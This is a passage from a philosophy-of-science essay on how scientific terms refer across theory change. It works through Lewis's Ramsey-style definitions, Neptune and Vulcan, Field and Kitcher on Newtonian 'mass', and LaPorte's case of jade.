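Reinikainen argues that a word for observable things can fail to refer even when no false description is involved. People accused of witchcraft shared no underlying property that made them a distinct kind, so "witch" referred to nothing. He contrasts this with an example from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, in which ornithologists coin "Key sparrow" for some apparent birds in Florida that turn out to be robots. Thomasson would say that there are no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists accidentally named the robots, since these share a maker and a design, but he admits that people might decide to treat the word as empty.

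Hao describes how Putnam limited reference for unobservable things with a principle of the benefit of the doubt. Under this principle, we assume that earlier speakers would have accepted reasonable corrections to a mistaken description. Putnam thought that, by this standard, Niels Bohr's early use of "electron" referred but "phlogiston" did not, because correcting the description of phlogiston to fit oxygen would be unreasonable. Hao objects that Putnam gave no satisfactory criterion for telling reasonable corrections from unreasonable ones. Without one, two historians can agree on every fact about how scientists introduced a term and still disagree about whether it named anything.

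## The view that a term names whatever best fills its role

The American philosopher David Lewis offered a more definite rule than Putnam's for deciding whether a term with a false description still refers. Scientists usually introduce a new term as part of a theory about what the named thing does. According to Lewis, the term names whatever does those things. If nothing does all of them, the term names whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough.

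### Lewis's method

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) illustrates the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. Among other things, X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names before, and all they know about the names comes from the detective's story.

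Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, had already set out the general procedure:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[X, Y, Z], where "X", "Y" and "Z" are its new terms. Every other word in it is an old term, which the audience already understood.
2. Replace the new terms with variables. The result, T[x, y, z], is a formula that some people satisfy and others do not: "x was Body's partner in Uganda, y set a bomb in the attic", and so on.
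3. Look for things that satisfy the formula when taken in order. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard do, they are a realization of the theory.
4. If there is exactly one realization, the new terms name its members, so X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. If there is none, the new terms name nothing.

⟨X, Y, Z⟩ = the one triple ⟨x, y, z⟩ such that T[x, y, z]. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, emphasize that this defines all the names at once. Defining them one by one would be circular, because the description of X mentions Y and Z.

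Lewis also gives a scientific example. Physiologists propose that certain cells secrete an unknown substance, a hormone, that controls the speed of certain chemical reactions. Biochemists later find that a substance with a known formula does this, and that nothing else does. Lewis argued that scientists must then accept that the hormone is that substance, because this follows from the definition of "hormone" and the biochemists' discovery. Most philosophers of the time thought instead that scientists accept such identities because they make science as a whole simpler.

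Lewis originally held that the new terms also name nothing if a theory has more than one realization. Such a term would be like "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons. The philosopher John Winnie had offered a proof that no theory has only one realization, but the proof allows words such as "bigger than" to change their application among unobservable things. Lewis kept the application of old terms fixed, which rules out most of Winnie's extra realizations. He also proposed testing his rule by seeing whether people would call a theory false on learning that it had two realizations. The blog post *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* calls the rule much worse than Lewis realised and says that he later dropped it.

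### Neptune and Vulcan

Lewis knew that scientific theories rarely have exact realizations. Suppose the detective made one small mistake and Y really went to the attic at 11:37. Nobody fits the story as he told it, but Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the corrected story. They are a near-realization, a set of things that comes close to making the theory true. Lewis says that the three names should refer to them.

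In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and he calculated where the planet should be. Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found a planet within one degree of that position. Le Verrier had put its average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's and its year at about 217 of ours. The true figures are about 30 and 165, so Neptune did not fit his theory exactly, but it was a near-realization of it. Astronomers chose the name "Neptune" only after the discovery, but on Lewis's view, if Le Verrier had named his planet in advance, that name would have referred to Neptune from the start.

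In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same explanation for Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed that unseen matter, perhaps a planet, lay even closer to the Sun. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan, and several thought they had seen it, but no sighting was confirmed. In 1915 Einstein explained the extra turning by the curvature of space and time around the Sun, without a planet.

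We can describe the difference in terms of economy by comparing five claims about each planet. Le Verrier's first planet was supposed to disturb Uranus, lie beyond it, be near the calculated place in September 1846, be 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and take 217 years to go round. The first three claims are true of Neptune. Vulcan was supposed to cause the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, be a solid body, travel around the Sun, stay inside Mercury's orbit, and sometimes cross the Sun's face. Only the first claim is true of the curvature of spacetime. A rule mapping a name to something adds 10 units, while mapping the name to nothing takes no rule but makes all five claims false.

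| Mapping | False claims | Total at 5 units an exception | Total at 12 units an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Verrier's first planet to Neptune | 2 | 20 | 34 |
| Le Verrier's first planet to nothing | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| "Vulcan" to the curvature near the Sun | 4 | 30 | 58 |
| "Vulcan" to nothing | 5 | 25 | 60 |

If each exception counts for 5 units, the simplest mapping gives the first planet's name a referent and leaves "Vulcan" without one. If each counts for 12, the simplest mapping makes "Vulcan" refer to the curvature, which is surely wrong. Astronomers had searched for Vulcan by looking for a dark dot on the Sun or a faint light beside it during an eclipse, and they did not conclude in 1915 that Einstein had found it.

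### How near is near enough

Lewis's view comes closest to making the best-fitting mapping correct by definition. For a causal theorist, a good fit is only evidence that a historian has found the right referent, whereas for Lewis reference largely consists in fit. His original method ignores the length of the referent's description, but his later work moved towards taking it into account. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that the distinction between natural and non-natural properties became central to his thinking about language in the 1980s. Natural properties are, roughly, those that make things genuinely alike. Lewis suggested that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the most basic properties, so a preference for natural referents has much the same effect as a penalty for long rules.

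If Lewis is right, speakers must have meant whatever the best mapping assigns to their words. But a historian still needs evidence about the speakers to find out what the theory claimed and which claims mattered most. Lewis admitted that near-realization is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand".

Counting false claims is not a good enough measure of how well something fits a role. Le Verrier's errors about his planet's distance and year are one error, because Kepler's third law gives the year from the distance. Some errors also matter more than others. Suppose one trio did everything in the detective's story but at quite different times, and another kept to his timetable but never fired a shot. More of the detective's sentences may be false of the first trio, but they are the murderers, and the guests would say that he had been talking about them.

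Even people who agree on how to measure fit can disagree about how close it must be. In 1847 the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued that Neptune was not the planet the calculations had pointed to, and that Galle's discovery was a happy accident. Le Verrier rejected this. Both men knew that Neptune's orbit differed from the predicted one, but they disagreed about whether the difference was too large for Neptune to count as the predicted planet.

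Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, suggests a different kind of cut-off, on which certain beliefs are not negotiable, however well a candidate fits the others. He allows a theory of colour to correct some ordinary beliefs, but if it implies that colours vanish when nobody is looking, then whatever it calls "colours" may not deserve the name. Lewis concedes that there is no sharp way to tell which beliefs are not negotiable, but thinks the indecision is harmless within limits. That is plausible for "colour", but the indecision is a serious problem for "impetus". The word may have named momentum if the belief that a moving stone needs a mover was negotiable, but otherwise it named nothing.

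Lewis's first step, stating the theory as a set of axioms, can also be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* points out that accounts of this type assume this can be done, but for some theories nobody has yet done it satisfactorily.

A historian must also decide which version of a theory to use, because scientists keep revising it. Lewis considered using whichever version scientists currently accept, but then the meanings of its terms would change with every correction, as Feyerabend had suggested. Two physicists who disagreed slightly about the value of a constant would mean different things by the same words. Lewis also considered keeping the original version and letting its terms name the nearest near-realization. A historian might then know more than a physicist about the meaning of a word the physicist uses every day. Lewis thought both options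 were defensible despite their drawbacks and did not choose between them. The second seems better for translating old texts, because it does not depend on what scientists believed later.

### Adding a cause to the description

According to the causal-descriptive theory, a term names whatever causes certain phenomena in roughly the way its users said. The theory therefore gives claims about causes priority over other claims, such as those about the length of a planet's year.

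Hao adapts an example from Berent Enç to show why speakers need some description of how the cause works. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning he finds his teacup broken. Unless he has inferred something about the culprit, perhaps from tooth marks on the leaves, he has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke the cup.

Hao describes an early version of the theory by Robert Nola (1980), in which scientists introduce a term for things with a causal power that produces an observed result in certain circumstances. The term fails to refer if nothing has that power. Nola noticed the awkward consequence that if Le Verrier had introduced a name for the planet with the power to disturb Uranus, he could have known without any observation that the planet, if it existed, had that power. Hao answers that a description can help speakers identify a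 referent without becoming part of the word's meaning. For example, physicists named beta particles for their part in radioactive decay before discovering that they were electrons. Later physicists can use either word without thinking of the experiments behind it.

Stathis Psillos (2012) states the condition for reference more formally. In Hao's summary, a term refers to x if and only if

x causes phenomena Φ, and D(x),

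where D describes how x is causally connected with the phenomena. For "Vulcan", Φ is the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, and D could be "x is a planet whose pull turns the orbit". The curvature meets the first condition but not the second, so "Vulcan" names nothing. Neptune meets both of the corresponding conditions for Le Verrier's first planet. Its actual distance and year do not matter, because they are not in D.

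This works only if D contains the right amount of detail. If D includes Le Verrier's figure for the distance, Neptune no longer satisfies it. If D says only that x acts on Mercury through gravity, then "Vulcan" names the curvature after all, because gravity is curvature in Einstein's theory. Psillos recognized how serious this problem was and replied that scientists generally associate enough descriptions with a term to pick out its referent, but not so many that a change of theory would leave it without one. Hao objects that we can't rely on scientists to strike this balance, because early physicists firmly attributed several properties to electrons that electrons lack according to quantum theory.

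Psillos had earlier required D to state the properties that make something the kind of thing it is. He later replaced these with "stable identifying properties", as Rivat (2025) explains in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*. Rivat finds the new requirement too vague. A property can seem indispensable to an explanation until a later theory shows that scientists could have made the same predictions without it.

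### Putting the experiment into the description

Hao tries to make D exactly true by limiting what it covers. D states the causal properties that the referent shows in an experiment and the conditions of that experiment. The conditions include instructions for building the apparatus, such as pouring isopropyl alcohol into a clear-sided container, and facts about the surroundings, such as room temperature. Early physicists could not know where their theories would break down, but they knew how to build a cloud chamber, a device that shows the tracks of charged particles. According to current physics, a chamber built to their instructions still detects the same particles.

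This view explains how one word can have two referents. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli used "neutron" for an undetected particle emitted in beta decay, and in 1932 James Chadwick used it for a massive neutral particle found in his experiments. They had different causal descriptions in mind, so Pauli referred to what physicists now call neutrinos and Chadwick to neutrons.

For Hao, a term linked to an experiment fails to refer if nothing has the stated causal properties even under the stated conditions. The test is stricter for a term with no link to any phenomenon, which refers only if something fits its theoretical description exactly. On this account, "quark" had to meet the stricter test when Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, because experiments had not yet connected them with anything observed.

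Hao's account is most vulnerable where it lets a referent merely appear to have a property under certain conditions. Within the accuracy of nineteenth-century telescopes, something near the Sun appeared to pull on Mercury as a small planet would. If appearing to do this counts as D, the curvature of spacetime satisfies D and "Vulcan" refers. Hao could answer that the referent must really have the property under some less detailed description that ignores only negligible effects, and that no such description makes the curvature a planet. That seems right, but the apparatus instructions can't settle which appearances count, so the answer relies on later physics.

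### Letting the later theory supply the description

Iikawa and Sasaki (2024) openly rely on later physics. As Hao reports their view, a term refers to whatever uniquely satisfies the core causal description that a relevant future theory associates with it. Earlier speakers need not have known that description, but they must have shared some other descriptions with the future theory, and the core description must explain why the shared ones pick out the referent. For example, modern astronomy's account of Neptune's mass and orbit explains why "the planet that disturbs Uranus" picks out Neptune. A term fails to refer if the later theory keeps none of the earlier descriptions or if nothing satisfies the later theory's core description.

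Hao objects that this account does not tie a term to observed phenomena. It therefore treats things that scientists first found by experiment the same way as things they first proposed in theory and later confirmed.

The account also has difficulty with abandoned words. Joseph Priestley called a gas he had isolated "dephlogisticated air", and later chemists called it oxygen. Read strictly, the account needs a later theory that associates a description with Priestley's phrase, but chemists stopped using the phrase. A defender could say that "oxygen" replaced it, but that assumes the two expressions have the same referent, which is what the account was supposed to establish. The reply also makes the test of a mapping less independent, because the new theory supplies both the candidate referent and the description the candidate has to satisfy.

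### Limiting the term to where the theory is accurate

Rivat wants to judge reference before anyone knows the next theory. On his account, a term refers only to something that scientists can specify within the range where their theory makes accurate predictions. The referent must cause the phenomena in that range and satisfy the theory's core description, which must be limited to the same range.

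Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus illustrates this view. In the early 1910s Rutherford, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and an unexpected number bounced back. Rutherford inferred that each atom has a small, massive, charged centre. The energy of the particles gave him an upper limit on the centre's radius and a lower limit on its mass, but was too low to reveal anything inside it. Rivat therefore takes "atomic nucleus" to have referred to the compact centre as a whole. Describing the centre as a point did not help fix the reference, so the term still referred to something after protons and neutrons were discovered inside it.

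Rivat's main evidence comes from effective theories, which physicists write so as to show where their predictions are likely to fail. He rewrites Newton's law for a body of mass m falling toward the Earth, whose mass is M, as

m d²r/dt² = −(GMm/r²)[1 + b₁(r₀/r) + b₂(r₀/r)² + …].

Here G is the gravitational constant, r is the distance from the Earth's centre, and r₀ is a short distance at which the law breaks down. The numbers b₁, b₂ and so on represent the effects of unknown physics. Physicists can write this series without knowing the theory that will replace Newton's. If r₀ is 2GM/c², where c is the speed of light, it is about 9 millimetres for the Earth. At the Earth's surface r₀/r is then about 1.4 billionths, so the corrections are tiny unless the b's are enormous. Rivat concludes that "gravity" in Newton's theory refers to a relation between massive bodies that are slow, not too dense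 and far enough apart, and that it will still refer to this relation whatever the next theory implies about short distances.

On this account, a term fails to refer if the properties that identify its supposed referent lie outside the range where the theory is accurate. Rivat says that "ether" and "phlogiston" fail for this reason. Hao objects that the rule also excludes some terms that do refer. Priestley referred to the gas he had isolated even though his theory of it was completely wrong and so, in Hao's view, had no range where it was accurate.

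The rule may also be too generous. Galileo treated heaviness as a quality inside a falling body, while Newton explained the fall by a force between the body and the Earth. Rivat replies that the two descriptions cover different ranges. Near the ground, the force per unit of mass is almost constant, so we can leave the Earth out and treat Newton's force as a property of the falling body. He admits that many details of this reinterpretation are missing. If narrowing the range can turn a relation between two bodies into a quality of one, it may also let the rule find referents for terms that ought to count as failing to refer.

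A limited range does not always leave a single candidate, because two quantities may agree so closely within it that no experiment of the time could have told them apart. Under Lewis's original rule for ties, the term would then refer to nothing. That is hard to accept for a word such as "mass", which physicists used successfully for two centuries.

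## Newtonian mass and the view that one term can have several referents

Field treats ties of this kind differently from Lewis. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), he proposed that the term refers partly to each candidate. His example was "mass" as Newton's followers used it. Kuhn thought the word's referent had changed when physicists accepted relativity.

### Two quantities for one word

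In special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, two quantities have a claim to be Newton's mass. Proper mass, also known as rest mass, stays the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass is proper mass multiplied by a factor called gamma, which depends on speed:

relativistic mass = γm, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here m is the proper mass, v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. A body at rest has a gamma of 1, so its two masses are equal. At 0.6 of the speed of light, v²/c² is 0.36, so gamma is 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1/0.8 = 1.25. A body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram then has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

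Newton's followers never measured the mass of a body moving nearly that fast. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed gamma exceeds 1 by only about 5 parts in a billion. For a one-kilogram weight moving with the Earth, the two masses differ by about 5 micrograms.

Newton's followers believed that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, because momentum in relativity is γmv, where m is proper mass. For the 1-kilogram body at 0.6 of the speed of light, momentum is 1.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.75, in units of kilograms times the speed of light. This equals the body's relativistic mass times its velocity, whereas its proper mass times its velocity is only 0.6.

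Field concluded that "mass" in Newton's usage "partially denoted proper mass and partially denoted relativistic mass" (quoted in Rivadulla 2004, *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*). Field calls this partial denotation because the word does not determinately name either quantity.

Field returned to the idea in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with an older example. Before Newton, nobody distinguished a body's mass from its weight, and on the Earth's surface the two are almost exactly proportional. Suppose a 3-kilogram rock lies on the Moon, where things weigh about a sixth of what they weigh here, and a 1-kilogram rock lies on the Earth. The rock on the Moon has more mass but less weight. Field holds that there is no fact about which rock was "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense. He rejects the view that "heavier" referred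 to nothing, because then people would never have said anything true when they called one thing heavier than another.

### When a sentence with an indeterminate word is true

Field proposed a rule for deciding which Newtonian statements are true if "mass" has no single referent. In this case, an admissible assignment gives "mass" one of its two partial referents throughout a sentence. The sentence is true if it is true on every admissible assignment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

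| Statement | "Mass" as proper mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Result under Field's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | True | True | True |
| Mass does not depend on speed | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Mass does not depend on speed, and momentum is mass times velocity | False | False | False |
| Force is mass times acceleration | False | False | False |

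The fourth statement joins the second and third with "and". It is false on both assignments because each makes one half false, although neither half by itself is false on both. This odd-looking result describes the failure of Newton's mechanics rather well. Physicists discovered that no quantity behaves in both ways, but this does not show which of the two beliefs was mistaken. Field can therefore explain how relativity contradicts Newton's theory even though "mass" had no determinate referent.

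The last statement fails for a different reason. Rivadulla gives the relativistic force as γ³ma along the direction of motion and γma across it, where a is the acceleration. No single mass fits both formulas. At 0.6 of the speed of light, a 1-kilogram body resists a push from behind as if its mass were about 1.95 kilograms and a push from the side as if it were 1.25 kilograms.

Some philosophers deny that a word can lack a determinate referent in this way. Field discusses an argument by Timothy Williamson which, applied to "mass", would go as follows. Either the word named proper mass or it did not, so there is a fact either way, even if nobody can ever discover it. Field finds this "beyond belief". He accepts that some facts are beyond discovery, such as certain details of the inside of a black hole, but he does not think that what earlier physicists referred to is hidden like that. This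 seems right, because a historian who knew everything that Newton's followers said, did and were inclined to say would have nothing left to find out about what they referred to.

### Whether "mass" named proper mass all along

The philosophers John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in *Against indeterminacy* (1977). They argued that there is strong evidence that the Newtonian word "mass" referred to what relativity calls "proper mass". If so, Newtonians were right that mass does not depend on speed, but wrong that momentum is mass times velocity.

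Rivadulla agrees and supports the claim with a calculation. Observers who move relative to one another disagree about a body's energy E and its momentum p, but they all get the same result for

m = √(E²/c² − p²)/c.

For the 1-kilogram body at 0.6 of the speed of light, E/c is 1.25 and p is 0.75 in the units used above. The difference of their squares is 1.5625 − 0.5625 = 1, so m is 1 kilogram. An observer travelling with the body finds a p of 0 and an E/c of 1, which also gives 1 kilogram. Rivadulla concludes that mass in relativity belongs to the body itself, as Newton's followers thought it did, and that momentum and energy, not mass, grow with speed.

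Most physicists now speak in this way. Brown's *On the concept of mass in relativity* (2007) reports that the use of relativistic mass had declined over the previous fifteen years, partly because of standard practice in particle physics. Einstein wrote in a 1948 letter that no clear definition could be given for the mass of a moving body. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* objects that the familiar English translation of the letter is misleading, but in the corrected translation that Rivadulla prints, Einstein still prefers rest mass.

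Field has a good answer to the argument from modern usage. By Brown's account, physicists were debating which definition of "mass" would be most logical and least confusing to beginners. Those are reasons to use the word a certain way from now on, and they have little bearing on what people meant by it in 1750. Physicists also still constantly use the quantity whose name they dropped, which is the body's energy divided by c². Rivadulla appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not multiply things without need, and complains that Field was misled by having too many mass concepts. But simplifying the modern vocabulary would not make the older usage more definite.

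Newton's own text gives Earman and Fine better support. Fleisner (2012), in *La referencia del término de magnitud física "masa"*, finds three conceptions of mass in the *Principia*, Newton's main work on mechanics: the quantity of matter in a body, the body's resistance to a change of motion, and what the body's gravity is proportional to. The first is Newton's opening definition, and it favours proper mass, since a stone does not seem to gain matter by moving faster. Newton also defined momentum, which he called the quantity of motion, in terms of mass and velocity. A supporter of Earman and Fine could therefore say that "momentum is mass times velocity" is true by definition. But momentum defined as proper mass times velocity is not conserved when fast particles collide. Newton's followers believed that momentum is conserved, so they would still be mistaken, but about a different principle.

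Newtonians also believed that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, as it should be if mass is the quantity of matter. This belief favours relativistic mass. Coffey's *On the Ontology of Particle Mass and Energy in Special Relativity* describes eight identical particles flying outward from a point at equal speeds. If each has a proper mass of 1 kilogram and moves at 0.6 of the speed of light, their proper masses add up to 8 kilograms, but the group has a proper mass of 10 kilograms. Their relativistic masses do add up to 10 kilograms. So the phrase "quantity of matter" supports proper mass for a single body speeding up, but relativistic mass for several bodies taken together.

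The corrections that physicists accepted are better evidence, because physicists trained in Newton's mechanics had to decide which belief to give up. Rivadulla reports that Hendrik Lorentz proposed in 1899 that mass depends on speed, and that Wolfgang Pauli's 1921 book on relativity helped the idea persist. In a 1962 book, Max Born still wrote that a body's mass would become infinite at the speed of light. These physicists kept the formula for momentum and gave up the belief that mass is independent of speed. Later physicists did the reverse. If the older usage had clearly favoured proper mass, the first correction should have struck physicists as a misuse of the word. Many of them accepted it for decades, which is fairly strong evidence for Field's view.

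Norton thinks that the two theories share a referent because they can only be compared at low speeds, where both assign almost the same mass to the Moon. That is a good reason to think that the Newtonian word "mass" named something in relativity. But proper mass and relativistic mass also agree at low speeds, so we cannot use the agreement to determine which of them the word named. Field's conclusion may still apply to few other terms. Papineau argues that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate. "Mass" is unusual in having two candidates so close together, each supported by a central principle of the old theory.

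### Different referents for different uses

Kitcher also allows a word to have several referents, but he divides them among its tokens, which are individual uses of the word. Kitcher (1982) says in *Genes* that each token gets its referent from an initiating event, in which someone is in causal contact with a thing or intends to refer to whatever fits a description. Most speakers inherit the referent from others, as in the causal theory.

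A word's reference potential is the set of ways a community can fix what individual uses of the word refer to. Kitcher defines it more exactly as the set of initiating events that speakers are disposed to accept for the word's tokens. Chemists, for example, first fixed the reference of "acid" by applying the word to samples. Later they could also fix it by describing an acid as a compound able to supply hydrogen ions, so the word's reference potential grew. People who use several methods assume that they all pick out the same thing. If that assumption is wrong, different tokens of the word may have different referents.

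Kitcher applied this idea to Joseph Priestley's chemistry before turning to "gene". In his view, geneticists were always talking about pieces of chromosomes, even those who doubted that genes had anything to do with chromosomes. But they divided chromosomes differently on different occasions, so "gene" did not always refer to the same pieces.

Kitcher determines what a token refers to by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker produced it. Scientists usually want to refer to the same things as their colleagues, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify. These aims can conflict, and the one that mattered most on a given occasion determines the referent. Like Sankey, Kitcher accepts incommensurability only in a limited, harmless sense, which he takes to be a mismatch between reference potentials.

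Field grants that some pre-Newtonian uses of "heavier than" may have fitted mass better and others weight, but he thinks they roughly balanced, so that the term was indeterminate whenever anyone used it. Kitcher would let each use have its own referent. Suppose an eighteenth-century physicist wrote, "By mass I mean whatever must be multiplied by velocity to give momentum," and on another page used "mass" for the amount of iron in a cannonball. Kitcher could take the first use to refer to relativistic mass and the second to proper mass. For Field, neither would have a determinate referent unless the physicist's usage as a whole fitted one quantity better than the other.

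Kitcher's view works well when the old texts contain such explicit definitions. Without them, it can be too charitable. A historian could take "mass" to refer to proper mass in "mass does not depend on speed" and to relativistic mass in "momentum is mass times velocity". Both parts of the combined statement would then be true, and relativity would no longer contradict it. Field prevents this by requiring one assignment for the whole sentence. Kitcher can prevent it too, because he distinguishes beliefs that fix a word's reference from beliefs merely about the referent. The historian would have to show that the momentum formula fixed the reference of "mass" on that occasion. Most uses in old physics books probably provide no evidence of this, and for those Field's description seems more accurate.

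### The cost in economy

Both views need a longer mapping than a one-word translation does. The comparison uses four Newtonian principles: mass does not depend on speed, momentum is mass times velocity, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and force is mass times acceleration. As before, each rule adds 10 units and each exception adds 5. The last column also counts statements that are neither true nor false as exceptions.

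| Mapping of "mass" | Rules | False | Neither | Total, counting only false statements | Total, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper mass | 1 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Relativistic mass | 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Field: partly each | 2 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 40 |
| Kitcher: each in its own context | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Kitcher's total is too low because it leaves out the words needed to say which uses fall under which rule. Even so, his mapping could become the simplest if exceptions counted for much more than 10 units each. Field's mapping looks simple only if statements without a truth value add nothing to its total. That is too generous, since Newton's followers thought those statements were true.

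The simplest mapping in the table translates "mass" as "relativistic mass", the reading that Earman and Fine rejected and that most physicists have since abandoned. It has one fewer exception than the other one-word translation, and without the principle about wholes and parts, the two would tie at 20 units. Adding thousands of ordinary measurements would not break this tie, because a statement such as "the cannonball has a mass of 2 kilograms" is equally accurate on both readings and adds no exceptions to either.

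The American philosopher Steve Leeds would say that such a tie between translations reflects no further fact about reference. As Field reports his view, talk about what other people's words refer to makes sense only relative to a translation into our own words, and sometimes no single translation is best. Leeds denies that our own words can be indeterminate. Field replies that physicists already expect a future theory of gravity to replace some of the quantities in Einstein's, and that the words for those quantities probably neither refer straightforwardly nor fail to refer. If Field is right, a historian who translates "mass" as "proper mass" may be translating one indeterminate word into another.

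Field's mapping is the longest translation of "mass", but it best fits the evidence about the speakers. A one-word translation is shorter because it leaves that evidence out. Newton's followers relied on both principles and had no reason to choose between them. When physicists did have to choose, they gave up first one principle and then the other.

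## Jade and the view that later decisions settle reference

Some philosophers think that the past use of many scientific words, such as "mass", leaves open what the words apply to, especially in cases nobody has met yet. People use a word without difficulty until something new turns up, and then they decide whether the word covers it. These philosophers think the decision makes the word's meaning more precise, though the people making it usually believe they are finding out what the word always meant.

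### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that almost every word for things we observe has this feature, which he called porosity in German. His colleague William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture". *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that however tightly we define an expression, there are always possible cases where there is no right answer about whether it applies. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists some of Waismann's examples, including a gigantic cat and radioactive gold. Suppose an animal looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to an enormous size, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and our past use of "cat" favours neither answer.

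Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Bald" is vague because we keep meeting people who are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. "Cat" can have open texture even if no one has ever met an unclear case.

But a question can have an answer even if speakers hesitate over it. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann fails to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. A jeweller who can't say whether a strange metal is gold may only need a better test. Showing that usage left the case undecided requires more than hesitation, such as evidence that speakers could have either applied the word or withheld it without misusing it.

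The American philosopher Mark Wilson offered a story of this kind in 1982. The people of an isolated island have a word for birds, the only large flying things they know. In one version, they first see an aeroplane in the air and call it a bird. In the other, they first come across an aeroplane after it has crashed in the jungle, with its crew living in the wreck. They do not call it a bird, even after they learn that aeroplanes fly. In both versions, the islanders think they are using the word as they always have.

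A causal theorist could answer that the first group made a mistake, because aeroplanes do not share the underlying nature of the birds that the islanders' ancestors named. That seems right if the islanders withdraw the word once they learn that people build aeroplanes. If they learn this and still talk about metal birds and feathered birds, it is hard to see what mistake they made. Wilson's story shows that two incompatible extensions of a word can seem equally natural, but the story is invented, so it can't show that this happens in practice.

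### LaPorte's argument

In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), the philosopher Joseph LaPorte argued that later decisions settle reference. The tradition he opposes holds that scientists investigate the essences of things and thereby discover what words such as "fish" applied to all along. LaPorte replies that sentences such as "whales are not fish" were vague in the language of earlier speakers, and that scientists then refined the terms to make the sentences true. He makes the same argument about minerals.

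LaPorte agrees with the causal theory of reference that people can name a kind by using samples, but he denies that this keeps a word's reference stable. Samples leave room for choice about what the word applies to, because things people find later may resemble the samples in some important ways but not in others.

According to Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte thinks Putnam's refusal to count XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, as water is a permissible way to make "water" more precise, but that counting it as water would have been permissible too. If so, a speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" said something neither true nor false.

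People originally applied "topaz" only to a yellow stone, and later extended it to blue stones with basically the same microstructure. But they kept "ruby" for red stones, even when they found stones of other colours with the same microstructure. "Sapphire" once meant the blue stones of ruby's mineral, corundum, and the gem trade now uses it for every colour of corundum except red. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* takes such cases to show that no consistent policy governs these changes. "Ruby" is weak evidence against the causal theory, since its users may always have meant a red variety of stone. LaPorte therefore needs a case in which people seemed to be naming a substance, met a different substance, and extended the word to it, and he uses jade as his example.

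### How two minerals came to share a name

Chinese carvers have worked the stone they call *yu*, usually translated as "jade", for about ten thousand years. Douglas (2005), in *A Review of Some Recent Research on Early Chinese Jades*, says they preferred nephrite, a rock made of interlocking fibres, but also used other stones. The most admired nephrite came from rivers near Khotan, in what is now Xinjiang, and the best of it was nearly white.

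A second stone reached China from northern Burma. It was often bright green, and the Chinese eventually called it *fei cui*, after the kingfisher. Mineralogists call its best-known component jadeite.

Douglas says that jadeite was unknown in China until the eighteenth century. Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026) puts its arrival much earlier, on the basis of records from Yunnan, the Chinese province next to Burma. These are some of the names that it finds for the Burmese stone:

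| Year | Name | Rough translation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1475 | *yu*, *lüyu* | jade, green jade |
| 1488 | *yushi* | jade stone |
| 1719 | *fei cui* | kingfisher |
| 1733 | *Yongchang biyu* | green jade from Yongchang |
| 1764 | *Yunnan yu* | Yunnan jade |
| 1777 | *fei cui yu* | kingfisher jade |

The early entries need some caution because archaeologists have found very few pieces from the period, so the identification depends largely on where the records say the stones came from. The 1719 entry is also odd, because its author, the historian Ni Tui, listed *fei cui* with the blue stones under *baoshi*, a class of gems that included rubies and sapphires. Like Wilson's islanders, the Chinese met something new in circumstances that suggested more than one classification, since the stone arrived with rubies but carvers could work it like nephrite.

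By the 1790s, according to the scholar Ji Yun, the Yunnan stone was a precious jade and cost far more than "real jade", by which he meant nephrite (translation given in Liu, Hughes and colleagues 2025, *Broken Bangle*). He writes that people had not formerly treated the stone as jade. They had thought it no better than a dull yellow stone from Lantian and used "jade" only as a suffix.

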